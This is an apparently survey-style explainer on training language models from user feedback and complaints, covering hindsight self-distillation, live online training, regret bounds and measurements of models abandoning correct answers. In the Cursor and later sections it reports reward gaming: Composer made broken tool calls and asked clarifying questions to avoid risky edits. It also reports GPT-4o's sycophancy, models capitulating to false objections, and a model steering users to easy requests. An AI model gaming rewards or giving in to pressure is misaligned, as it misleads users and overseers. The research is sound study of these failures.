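The trainer picks the hint that changes the model's predictions least, because large changes make training unstable and a vague or irrelevant hint can cause them. At each position, it lists the four most likely tokens without the hint and the four most likely with it, and counts how many appear on both lists. It chooses the hint with the highest total over the response. A hint with no effect would get a perfect score, so the rule depends on the judge having written useful hints.

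The distillation term covers the policy's four likeliest tokens at each position. It clips each log-probability difference to between −1 and +1, then weights it by the token's share of the probability. In the YES or NO example, clipping turns −2.48 and +1.10 into −1 and +1. If the trainer used only the comma and the end token, their weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, giving −0.67 and +0.33. In a separate experiment with tool use, half of the responses eventually hit the length limit without clipping, compared with a fifth with it.

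In the main test, Qwen3-32B played three users working on school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework solutions that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. None of them stated their preference in the opening message. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the model's first response to suit the user three times in a row. They compared the method with Mem0 and Cognee, which store information from past sessions without changing the model's weights. The table gives averages over the three users and five runs.

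| How the users shared the model | Verdicts and hints | Verdicts only | Hints only | Mem0 | Cognee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all three | 10.3 | 14.1 | 29.7 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| One model for each | 15.0 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

Hints helped only when combined with verdicts, probably partly because hints are rarer. The judge doesn't find one in every message. When each user had a separate model, the combined method was no faster than storing notes, although notes, unlike changed weights, take up space in every later prompt.

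The model needed fewer sessions when the distillation term included more tokens. With only the sampled token, it needed 31.0 sessions, more than with verdicts alone. With the two most likely tokens it needed 20.2, with four 10.3, and with twenty 9.8. This is the most direct evidence that the full distribution, or a good approximation to it, is worth the extra memory. The choice of hint also mattered. With a larger policy, Qwen3-32B, the method took 12.5 sessions with selected hints and 16.1 with randomly chosen ones, which was no better than the 15.8 with verdicts alone.

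The preferences in this test were easy to satisfy superficially. A grading comment passed if it had at least 100 tokens, and a teacher's comment passed if it contained phrases such as "well done!" The session counts don't measure whether the grading was right. The judge's instructions also treat every request for a change as negative feedback, even when the user has only thought of a new requirement.

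### Training on the text of the feedback

The hindsight policy treats a complaint as an instruction. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, treat it as a description of the response that provoked it. Their feedback-conditional policy learns to produce each response from the request and the feedback it received, by maximising

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, c),$$

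where $c$ is the text of the feedback, placed before the request. The £75 answer would follow "step 3 has an error", and a correct one would follow something like "clear and correct". When the model is in use, the developer puts praise in front of every request, and the model writes the kind of response that earns it.

This reverses Weston's forward prediction, which predicted the feedback from the response. It also makes the Bayesian formula literally true, because the ideal solution is $\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y)$. Conditioning on a complaint should therefore produce bad responses. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the trained model solved 68.5% of problems when conditioned on praise and 17.1% when conditioned on feedback that called the response incoherent and unfocused. When the feedback mentioned superfluous code, 74.3% of its solutions included code.

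In a second stage, the model answers new problems with praise in the prompt, a reviewer comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer together with the new comment. If an answer prompted with praise is wrong, the model learns to associate it with criticism. Luo and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano writing the feedback. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 27.0% before training, 28.8% after the first stage and 38.7% after the second. Reinforcement learning on numerical scores from the same reviewer reached 38.4%. Training the model to write the critiques, which is closer to forward prediction, lowered its score to 9.1%.

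Matching the results of training on a numerical reward is good for a method that never turns feedback into a number during training. But the reviewer's comments usually made clear whether the answer was right, so the result doesn't show that the model learned more from the words than it would have from a verdict alone. The researchers also used known answers to choose the first-stage data, taking one correct and one incorrect response to each problem.

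The average was 32.8% with feedback in the style of an ordinary user, such as "I'm not completely sure about the logic", and 35.3% with professional-style reviews in the same set-up. Real logs would add another difficulty, because the method needs enough trustworthy praise to learn what a praised response looks like. Some kinds of praise also disrupt training. When the prompts included praise for being concise, responses kept getting shorter and training became unstable until the researchers removed comments about length.

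### Pointing to the fault and explaining it

The remaining experiments, all from 2026, use model-written hints or worked solutions instead of users' messages. They are useful because they vary the hint but keep the rest of the method much the same.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested whether the token advantages identify the actual mistakes. They collected wrong solutions to logic puzzles and mathematics problems, and had strong models mark the faulty sentences. They scored each wrong solution with a hindsight policy that had in its context either the correct reference solution or a written critique, which quoted each faulty sentence and explained why it was wrong. To remove the effect of extra text alone, they subtracted the result obtained with a solution or critique written for a different problem.

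They measured the signal just after the first error and compared it, in standard deviations, with error-free stretches of the same response. The first number in each cell is how much more the hindsight distribution changed at the error than elsewhere, so it should be positive. The second is the effect on the probability of what the model had written there, so it should be negative. The results are for Qwen3-1.7B scoring its own solutions.

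| In the hindsight policy's context | Logic puzzles | Mathematics, medium | Mathematics, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | −0.17 / +0.11 | +0.14 / −0.14 | +0.07 / +0.17 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 / −0.62 | +0.99 / −0.90 | +0.78 / −0.54 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B | +0.16 / −0.07 | +0.25 / −0.14 | +0.18 / −0.07 |

The reference solution contained everything needed to find the mistake, but it barely changed the advantages. On the hard problems, it even made the faulty text slightly more likely. Maniparambil and colleagues explain that finding an error requires comparing two derivations, which a scoring pass has no opportunity to do. A model that writes a critique first makes the comparison in words, and the scoring pass can then use the result. GPT-5.2 wrote its critiques from the same reference solution, so they gave the hindsight policy no new facts about the problem.

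When the researchers separated the two parts of a critique, the quotation contributed most to locating the error and the reason contributed most to correcting it. Without the reason, the pressure against the faulty text shrank a great deal, and with a larger teacher it could vanish or reverse. A hint like "Step 3 has an error" gives only the location, so it should make the hindsight policy react in the right place, but the policy has to find the correction alone. "Multiply 60 by 0.2 in step 3" gives both the location and the correction.

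The critiques also made the hindsight policy more likely to continue with words such as "Wait" or "But". In the logic puzzles, such a word became the top choice for 23.9% of the tokens examined after an error and 7.7% of those examined after correct sentences. With the reference solution in context, both figures were 4.9%. Training on critiques may therefore teach the model, in part, to stop and check.

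### Copying the correct steps and leaving out the wrong one

In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared kinds of context by training Qwen3-1.7B on 282 competition-style problems. In one run, the hindsight policy had the reference solution in its context. In another, it had feedback from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which copied the solver's correct steps, replaced the first wrong one and continued from there to the answer. A third run used only a right-or-wrong reward. On 30 test problems, the average share of correct attempts was 35.8% with step-by-step feedback, 30.6% with the reference solution and 19.7% with the reward.

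The token advantages suggest this happened because a reference solution uses different wording from the solver's and often a different method, which made nearly every token of the solver's text less likely, even in correct solutions. Feedback that kept the solver's correct steps raised the advantages of the tokens in those steps and concentrated the penalty around the error.

The tokens' advantages depended heavily on what the feedback repeated. Correct tokens still got negative advantages if the feedback only stated that the solution was correct, without copying it, and wrong tokens got positive advantages if the feedback quoted the wrong step and then explained the mistake. Kara and Ersoy hypothesize that this happens because a language model that has seen a passage earlier in its context tends to continue it in the same way, but they didn't test this.

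The critiques in the previous experiment also quoted the faulty sentences and still had a corrective effect. The two results are compatible because Maniparambil's group measured the effect on the text just after the error, not on the quoted words. In another test, on solutions with human-marked errors, they found a corrective effect only after excluding the tokens the critique quoted.

For the coat, a developer could therefore give the hindsight policy steps 1 and 2 as the model wrote them, followed by "redo step 3: 20% of £60", and leave out "£15". However, the training evidence for this is thin. The researchers picked the best checkpoint for each measure on the same 30 test problems, and the feedback was a full correction, with the corrected steps and the final answer, which users seldom provide.

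### Placing the hint and diagnosing the failure

In a long task, a user may notice a mistake many steps after it happened. If a user complains about the wrong hotel at the end of a booking, the cause may be a date that the agent misread near the start. *HINT-SD* (Yeo, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the model read its entire failed attempt, name up to three turns that caused the failure and write a corrective hint for each. Training then applies each hint only at its own turn. The paper tests this with Qwen3-4B on BFCL v3, a benchmark of function calls, and AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps. The table gives average success rates over four attempts.

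| Training signal | BFCL v3 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 6.0% |
| Reward for the final result | 31.6% | 7.5% |
| Verdict and hint for each turn, as in OpenClaw-RL | 28.3% | 7.7% |
| Hints applied to the whole attempt, as in SDPO | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Hint at the first faulty turn only | 36.3% | 16.5% |
| Hints at up to three faulty turns | 41.9% | 18.5% |

OpenClaw-RL writes each hint from the message or tool output that immediately follows a turn, so it can miss a mistake that has no visible effect until later. The problem with applying a hint to the whole attempt is that the actions after a mistake follow from it, so the hindsight policy scores them in a situation it would have avoided.

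Yeo and colleagues also tested hint placement without any training. They gave the model the same hint either at the start of a new attempt or just before the faulty turn. On BFCL v3, the hint raised the success rate by 2.7 points at the start and 8.7 points just before the faulty turn. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points. In long tasks, a complaint is probably more useful next to the turn that caused the failure than before the whole attempt.

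The written diagnosis also mattered. Yeo's group got a success rate of 36.3% on BFCL v3 when the hint was the tools' raw output, 41.9% when it was the model's own explanation, and 48.6% when it was an explanation from the stronger GPT-5.4-mini.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation*, found the same in tasks that the model almost always failed. Ordinary SDPO can place a successful attempt at the same problem in the teacher's context, if the model has produced one. This isn't possible with a single attempt per problem, and on a task of labelling items in financial filings, the model learned much less from the failure messages alone. They then had the model write down the likely cause of each failure and keep a running list of lessons for later problems. With these additions, training with one attempt per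 problem gave better results than ordinary SDPO with eight attempts.

The difference was largest on a task that required writing short programs in an unfamiliar language, where the success rate was 35.8% with the full method and 0.6% with a version of SDPO. The full method also reused any successful solutions it found, so the diagnoses don't account for the whole gain.

A user's complaint resembles these failure messages, since it usually follows a single response and comes without a successful example. So it seems sensible to have a model turn the complaint into a short diagnosis and use that as the hint. But the diagnosis can be wrong. In Maniparambil's experiment, when critics had to find the errors, GPT-5.2 quoted a sentence within five sentences of a real error in 57% to 67% of the solutions, while Qwen3-1.7B did so in only 18% to 21% of its own. Both models were given the reference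 solution, which a developer working from a chat log doesn't have.

### Better teachers that produce worse students

A context can make the hindsight policy much more accurate and still be bad for training. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B three kinds of help with 725 competition problems and measured how many it solved in eight attempts. They then used the model with each kind of help as a teacher, trained a student from each, and tested the students on the AIME 2025 competition without help.

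| Help in the teacher's context | Problems the teacher solved | Student's score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 66% (no training) |
| Full solution | 95.9% | 56% |
| Plan of the solution | 99.4% | 56% |
| List of smaller problems | 99.2% | 63% |

All three students did worse than the model they started from. The drops amount to one to three of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, so they could partly be chance. A clearer sign of trouble is that some of the students' answers referred to "the given solution", although the students had received only the question. The teacher had written as if the reader could see the solution, and the students learned to do the same.

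Du and colleagues traced much of the signal to a few tokens. The 3% of tokens on which the teacher and the student disagreed strongly accounted for 52% of the combined difference in log-probability. To see where the training was steering the student, they had the teacher continue for a few words from such points, this time with a private, structured outline of the solution in its context. Within 16 tokens, 507 continuations mentioned the outline and 64 contained signs of a correction, such as "Wait—not necessarily."

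The remedy has two parts. First, the teacher sees only the parts of the outline that the student has already reached, plus the next step. Second, where the teacher and student disagree strongly, the trainer measures how likely the student was to produce the teacher's continuation. It gives little weight to very likely continuations, which teach the student nothing new, and to very unlikely ones, which often depend on the private text. With these changes, the model solved 72.5% of the problems in four competitions within eight attempts, 6.7 percentage points more than with ordinary self-distillation.

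User messages can leak in the same way, so the trained model could start apologising when nobody has complained, as with rewrites that mention the feedback. Clipping limits how much any single token can push the model towards this. A developer can also ask the model new questions before and after training, with no hint in the prompt, and compare its accuracy and how often it apologises or refers to earlier feedback.

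## Running the training loop on live users

In most of these experiments, researchers could give a model the same problem several times and get feedback on every attempt. A developer who trains on live conversations can't do that, because a customer asks about the coat once, reads one answer, and may or may not react to it.

### What changes when people are using the model

The developer can't repeat the experiment by showing the customer a second answer, because the customer has already seen the first. The developer usually can't recreate the situation either. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that the servers that train a model typically have no access to the environment where a user runs it. The servers receive only text about what happened.

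Feedback also arrives late. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, gets a user's reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect waits of several hours as agents take on longer tasks. If the developer updates the model in the meantime, the reaction refers to an older version, so the log needs to record which version wrote each response. The developer also has to decide how long to wait before treating a reaction as missing. A short wait favours quick complaints, such as "SHORTER", over those from customers who discover the wrong price at the till.

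Each update also changes what users ask next. In an invented example from *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026), 100 users try each of two email-writing models, starting with a routine request. Both models write a usable email 90% of the time, but the old model's emails are mostly generic and the new model's are mostly excellent. Users who get an excellent email come back with a difficult request, those who get a generic one make another routine request, and the rest leave.

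| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Usable emails, routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Usable emails, difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests | 80 routine, 10 difficult | 10 routine, 80 difficult |
| Usable emails, second requests | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good as the old one on both kinds of request, but it scores lower in a live test that counts usable emails. On the old model's second requests, it would have scored 87.8%, 4.4 points more than the old model. The harder requests it attracts lower its score by 15.6 points, leaving it 11.1 points behind.

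Training on the same count could teach a model to steer users towards easy requests, because doing so can raise its score. A real improvement can also go unnoticed, because users who have learned not to trust the old model with difficult emails won't immediately try them on the new one. Developers should therefore track the mix of requests and report results for each kind separately.

### Rounds, continuous updates and old logs

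*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) explains that online training, which keeps collecting new data, isn't always on-policy. For example, a service that gathers complaints every day but trains on them a month later is online but off-policy.

The simplest schedule is to work in rounds, as ReSpect did, by deploying a model, collecting reactions, training, testing and deploying again. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which studies training on choices between two responses, reports that shorter rounds give better results. But its periodic method restarts from the original model each round and trains on all the data so far, so ten rounds process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 rounds' worth of data, and a hundred rounds process 5,050. The paper's online method avoids this repeated training by updating the existing model as new choices arrive.

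However, restarting prevents damage from one round carrying over to the next, as may have happened with KTO in ReSpect, and it lets the developer remove bad data discovered later.

It is less clear how fresh the data must be. In their post on Tab, Cursor's model for suggesting edits, Jackson and colleagues note that the policy-gradient formula holds only for responses sampled from the model being updated. The Composer team says that old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

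*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found old data more useful than this suggests. The experiment sampled eight responses to each problem in a training set once, then trained only on those. Using batches of 32 instead of 256 meant more updates on increasingly outdated responses, yet it raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 41.9% to 44.2%. Occasional fresh responses were still important when the number of updates was fixed. Users' reactions, such as complaints, probably become outdated faster than correct mathematics answers, which stay correct.

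*AIGQ* (2026), a paper on a system that suggests searches to shoppers on Taobao, tested frequent updates on live users. Over ten days, daily updates based on clicks consistently raised the click-through rate. A chat service may gain less, since its feedback is scarcer and slower than clicks. A reasonable starting point is to leave enough time between updates for most reactions to arrive and all the tests to finish.

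### Regret and the formal guarantees

The coactive learning bound measured regret as the average shortfall from the best responses. Work on language feedback uses the total over $T$ conversations. If $r_{\max}$ is the best possible reward and $r(y_t)$ the reward for the response in conversation $t$, then

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_{\max} - r(y_t)\big].$$

A model that loses 0.3 per conversation and never improves has a regret of 300 after 1,000 conversations. If regret grows more slowly than the number of conversations $T$, the average loss per conversation approaches zero.

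In the formalisation by Xu and colleagues, where the reward stays hidden, the learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each describing which responses are good and what feedback they would receive. It can also score from 0 to 1 how badly a hypothesis conflicts with a message. For example, a hypothesis under which 20% of £60 is £15 conflicts with "step 3 has an error". Their algorithm, HELiX, repeats three steps:

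1. Keep every hypothesis whose total conflict with the messages so far is within a margin $\beta$ of the lowest total.
2. If some response is best under all the remaining hypotheses, give that response.
3. Otherwise, give the response with the highest reward under any remaining hypothesis, and use the user's reaction to rule out more of them.

This works only if feedback carries information about the reward and is right on average. Formally, the true hypothesis must have the lowest expected conflict with the messages. Occasional mistakes then average out. But if most users who comment share a mistake, such as believing that 20% of £60 is £15, a false hypothesis fits the messages best and the guarantee no longer applies.

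The transfer eluder dimension, $d$, is the measure of difficulty introduced earlier, the longest run of attempts whose rewards are still uncertain. An attempt's reward is uncertain if two hypotheses fit the feedback on earlier attempts about equally well but predict clearly different rewards for this one. If the feedback is random text, $d$ is infinite.

The main term in the regret bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d\,\beta\,T}$. If the learner knows only that conflict scores lie between 0 and 1, their total can vary by chance by about $\sqrt T$. The margin $\beta$ must be that wide to avoid discarding the true hypothesis, so regret grows as $\sqrt{d}\,T^{3/4}$, ignoring logarithms and the number of hypotheses. When the conflict score is a squared prediction error, a finer analysis keeps $\beta$ nearly constant, and regret grows as $\sqrt{dT}$. Halving the average loss takes 16 times as many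 conversations in the first case and four times as many in the second.

Missing feedback slows learning further. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) analyses a system that chooses among several models and gets feedback on a model only after using it $z$ times. In a rough calculation, if the system gets $T/z$ reactions and repeats each choice $z$ times between them, a regret of $\sqrt T$ becomes $z\sqrt{T/z} = \sqrt{zT}$. Getting one reaction in ten conversations therefore roughly triples the regret. The calculation assumes that reactions go missing on a fixed schedule, whereas real users are more likely to stay silent when they are satisfied or have given up.

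None of these guarantees covers a neural network trained by gradient steps. Xu's group tested HELiX by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play Battleship and Minesweeper, without changing its weights.

### Hindsight instructions and named requirements

*Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies a teacher who describes the request that a response would have suited. For the £75 answer, the teacher might say, "That's the price with 25% tax." The hidden reward is the probability that the teacher would give the user's original request as the description.

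They prove that with $K$ possible responses and $T$ rounds, every algorithm has some problem on which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT}$. In their construction, the teacher describes each response with one of two instructions, A or B, at random. For one response, the teacher chooses A slightly more often, by a margin of $\sqrt{K/T}$. Detecting a margin that small takes about $T/K$ attempts at each response, so checking all $K$ responses takes all $T$ rounds. Each wrong choice adds $\sqrt{K/T}$ to the regret, for a total of about $\sqrt{KT}$. Language models have far too many possible responses to try each one repeatedly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ responses of ten tokens.

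Learning becomes possible again if responses resemble one another in a way that the learner knows. Misra's group assumes that the probability of an instruction $x$, given response $y$ in context $s$, is

$$P(x \mid y, s) = f(x)^\top g(y, s),$$

where $f$ and $g$ are vectors of $d$ numbers and the learner knows $g$. (This $d$ is different from Xu's.) A description of one response then also provides information about responses with similar vectors. Regret grows as $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, with a factor that depends on $d$ and the class of candidate functions for $f$ but not on $K$. A pretrained language model has internal vectors that could serve as $g$, but nothing guarantees that they fit this formula. In an image-selection test where the assumption didn't hold, the group's algorithm still had 4.8% less regret than the next best method.

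A learner can also go wrong by accepting a hint too quickly. *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) treats a requirement the user mentions, such as a film from the 90s, as a proposal. The algorithm tries several responses that meet the requirement and adopts the requirement only if no feedback contradicts it. If feedback doesn't name requirements, the number of proposals to test grows with the number of candidates, $H$. If feedback names them reliably, the number grows as $K/p$, where $K$ is now the number of true requirements and $p$ is the chance that an informative message names a missing one. On a film recommendation task with up to 60 attempts, the method succeeded 86% of the time, compared with at most 48% for prompting methods.

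Few real users would tolerate 60 attempts. A developer can apply the same principle across users by giving a small share of them a model trained on the proposed change, then extending it to more users only if complaints about that behaviour fall.

### Cursor's production systems

Cursor has published accounts of two models trained on the reactions of live users. One of them, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, so even a short round produces plenty of data.

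| | Tab, September 2025 | Composer 1.5, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Whether the user accepts or rejects a suggestion | Users' responses, including reactions to the agent's edits |
| Time per update | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Measured effect | 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate | Edits that stay in the code +2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups −3.13%, delay −10.3% |
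| Reported gaming | None | Broken tool calls, and clarifying questions in place of risky edits |

The Composer figures come from a live comparison, but the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. Users may also have complained less because responses were faster, so the fall in complaints doesn't prove that the code got better.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live training, because users who want to finish their work will object. Their example of the clarifying questions is weak support for this. The share of the agent's responses that contained edits fell sharply, and the team noticed this through monitoring, not through the reward.

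A better choice of signal can prevent some of this. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first optimised Copilot for acceptance rate, then realised this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and keep, which rose by 20% with a new model. Cursor has since added another signal for specific mistakes. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the faulty turn and training on the resulting token probabilities, much like the hindsight policy.

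### Operating choices

Batches need to be large because individual reactions are noisy. Each Composer update draws on billions of tokens. In the Meta experiment with heart emoji, Han and colleagues collected at least a million prompts for each version of the chatbot. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% rise in hearts ran from 0.7% to 18.7%.

Longer conversations with the same users may not reduce this noise. In Li's simplified model, the uncertainty can grow with the number of turns if the user and the language model react strongly to each other. The number of users therefore matters more than the number of messages. Limiting how much each user contributes to a batch stops a few heavy users from dominating it and makes manipulation harder.

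A developer needs two separate groups of held-out users. The first group uses the new model, but the developer never trains on their conversations, so their results show whether the model also improves for people outside the training data. The second group keeps using the old model for comparison. Without it, the developer could mistake users' growing skill at writing requests for an improvement in the model.

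A fixed regression test gives every version the same questions and blocks a release if the results get worse. Cursor runs its own benchmark, CursorBench, among other tests before each Composer release. Meta scored versions of its chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts with the model that predicts hearts. Across ten versions, the scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users. But the developers hadn't trained any of those versions to earn hearts. Once they train a chatbot to raise its predicted score, a high score may mean only that it says goodbye more often. The test therefore needs measures that aren't part of the reward, such as factual accuracy. It also needs a second set of recent requests, since fixed questions gradually stop representing what users ask.

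Before releasing an update, developers should prepare to roll it back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o whose training included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests and a small live trial looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday could see that the model was too eager to please. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It now treats such behaviour as a reason to block a release. After a rollback, developers should also exclude the praise that the faulty version received from later training data, because it may bring the behaviour back.

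Users should know that their conversations may train the model, and they should be able to refuse without losing the service. Cursor's posts on Tab and Composer don't discuss consent. A developer should check permission again when assembling each batch, since users can change their minds. Deleting a conversation from the log doesn't remove its effect on the weights. If the developer records which conversations went into each version, the next round can start from a version that wasn't trained on the deleted conversation.

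The last choice is whether to train one shared model or one per user. A shared model learns from more data, and one user's correction to a tax calculation helps everyone. In the OpenClaw-RL test, one model shared by three users adapted in fewer sessions than three separate models, but those users had different tasks, so their preferences rarely conflicted. A separate model can follow one person's changing tastes, as in the test where a simulated user's preferences were reversed. However, most people provide little feedback for it to learn from.

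Some alternatives are cheaper than training a separate model for each user. In *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026) match each user to an existing model by asking the user to compare responses and, optionally, add a short comment such as "I need a cheap model". Cursor is exploring versions for organisations, which have more data than one person and whose members often share conventions. A general chat service can keep one shared model and store each user's tastes separately, as described earlier.

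## How wrong answers get reinforced, and what limits it

A developer who builds preference pairs from complaints marks the rewritten answer as preferred because it followed the feedback, whether or not it is right. Suppose a customer gets the correct price for the coat, £72, and replies "that's wrong". If the model then answers £75, the stored pair trains it to prefer £75 to £72. The other training signals have the same weakness. A penalty makes the £72 answer less likely, a hindsight policy that reads the complaint can lower the probability of the correct £12, and fine-tuning on a user's edit copies any mistakes in the edit.

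Wrong answers can enter the training data in three ways:

- The user is mistaken, so a correct answer becomes the losing sample.
- The user is right, but the model misapplies the hint. After "step 3 has an error", it might calculate the tax as £10 and answer £70, and then one wrong answer beats another.
- The user rewards something other than correctness, such as flattery, or deliberately approves a falsehood.

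### Telling a model that it is wrong

A model can change its answer in response to a complaint that contains no evidence. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, measured how often this happens with a model that predicts the main product of a chemical reaction. Each of their 5,000 test reactions has a recorded product, so a program could check every answer. The model, Resonance-8B, is Qwen3-8B trained in three stages: fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations, fine-tuning on its own verified answers, and DPO on pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers.

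The researchers sent a fixed message after each answer, right or wrong. The model could read its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. The table gives percentages after each of the three stages.

| What the model received | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question again, for a fresh attempt | 41.8 / 28.0 / 25.1 | 17.2 / 17.7 / 17.4 |
| A neutral request to review the answer | 5.7 / 3.2 / 3.6 | 1.3 / 1.1 / 1.8 |
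| A message that there may be an issue | 10.6 / 7.8 / 11.7 | 2.8 / 2.9 / 3.9 |
| A message that the answer is wrong | 31.0 / 21.5 / 32.3 | 6.3 / 6.0 / 6.4 |
| A message that an evaluator marked it wrong | 26.6 / 19.9 / 30.1 | 5.2 / 5.6 / 5.8 |

When told it was wrong, the model dropped 22% to 32% of its correct answers and repaired about 6% of its wrong ones. It dropped only 3% to 6% of its correct answers after the neutral request, so most of the losses came from the accusation rather than from having a second turn. Repairs are rare partly because each reaction has one recorded product and many possible wrong ones. A fresh attempt repaired nearly three times as many wrong answers as the complaint did, probably because the old answer wasn't there to influence the model.

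The DPO stage made the model more sensitive to criticism, even though a program had verified every winning sample. Before that stage, the model lost 11% of its accuracy when told it was wrong, and afterwards it lost 22%. The researchers trained each version only once, so another run might give a different figure. But a developer who uses the policy itself as the rewriting model should measure this loss again after every round, because training can change it.

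### Counting the pairs

With the rates rounded to 30% and 6%, we can work out what a model would learn from a set of complaints. Suppose 1,000 users write "that's wrong" and 900 of them are right.

| Original response | Rewrite | Pairs | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 54 | To prefer a right answer to a wrong one |
| Wrong | Wrong | 846 | To prefer one wrong answer to another |
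| Right | Wrong | 30 | To prefer a wrong answer to a right one |
| Right | Right | 70 | Nothing about correctness |

Although nine in ten users are right, more than a third of the pairs with one correct answer (30 of 84) favor the wrong one. In the largest group, 846 pairs, both answers are wrong. Some of the rewrites in that group repeat the original answer in new words, and training on the rest makes a different mistake more likely.

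Let $q$ be the share of complaints that are justified, $b$ the share of wrong answers that the model repairs, and $a$ the share of right answers that it loses. The helpful and harmful pairs are equal in number when $qb = (1-q)a$, which gives

$$q = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.06} \approx 83\%.$$

If fewer than 83% of the complaints are justified, the data contains more reversed pairs than correct ones. This count treats all pairs as equally influential, but DPO tends to end up giving the most weight to pairs that contradict the rest of the data. A developer should therefore aim for well above 83%.

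The share $q$ must also include messages that a detector wrongly labels as complaints. In the test described earlier, GPT-4o's dissatisfaction labels were right 83.3% of the time. If the wrongly flagged messages mostly followed correct answers, these errors alone could bring the data close to break-even. However, a harmless message should mislead the rewriting model less often than a false accusation.

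When a complaint says only that an answer is wrong, a fresh attempt is a better source of winning responses. At the rates measured after the DPO stage, 900 justified complaints would give about 157 pairs that prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and 100 false complaints would give about 25 that do the reverse. The share of complaints that must be justified for the two kinds of pairs to break even falls to 59%. This method uses the complaint only to identify the losing response, so it loses no information when the user has written just "that's wrong", but it would discard the detail in a message that said where the error was.

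### How much the rates vary

Other models and tasks give very different results. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) used trivia questions and four scripted objections, such as "Are you sure?" and a claim to be an expert. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven frontier models, six of them on an arithmetic task. Each of the six had to follow two counters through a series of updates and decide whether one of them ended above a threshold.

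| Model and test | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even share of justified complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance-8B, chemistry, after DPO | 32.3% | 6.4% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trivia | 41.8% | 12.5% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trivia | 43.1% | 14.0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, arithmetic, with its working shown, two wordings | 6% and 4% | 57% and 38% | 10% |

The trivia results roughly agree with the chemistry results, though the repair rates come from only 34 questions per model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did far better because it often redid the calculation. Under most of the polite objections, the share of its replies that showed working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91%, and about nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. By contrast, when a fairly confident user stated the opposite view, Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong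 ones, and 98% of its replies that showed no working switched answers.

The arithmetic question had only two possible answers, so a model that dropped the wrong one switched to the right one. Repairs were therefore much easier than in chemistry, and a break-even of 10% is unrealistic for most conversations. The useful finding is that two models can react to the same objection in opposite ways, one by checking its answer and the other by giving in.

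The wording of a complaint also matters, and its effect differs between models. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 49.7% of its right answers after "Are you sure?" and 37.7% after a user sounded upset. Llama-3.2-1B lost 37.8% after the question and 52.4% after the upset response. On moral questions, Huang and Zhang found that the models ranked in almost unrelated orders depending on whether the user stated an opposing opinion or merely disputed the answer. Each objection also had a much larger effect on questions where the model's answers already varied.

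Some mistaken users also give reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer 2,052 multiple-choice questions, then challenged each correct answer with an argument for a wrong option. Models wrote these arguments, which were therefore probably more polished than most users' would be. Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4% and Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5%. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models abandoned a smaller share of their correct answers, which is a reason to prefer a larger rewriting model.

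Presenting the argument as the model's own earlier reasoning raised the rate by 7.1 points on average. So having a model restate a user's complaint as its own diagnosis might make false complaints more persuasive, even though it helped in the experiments on token-level training.

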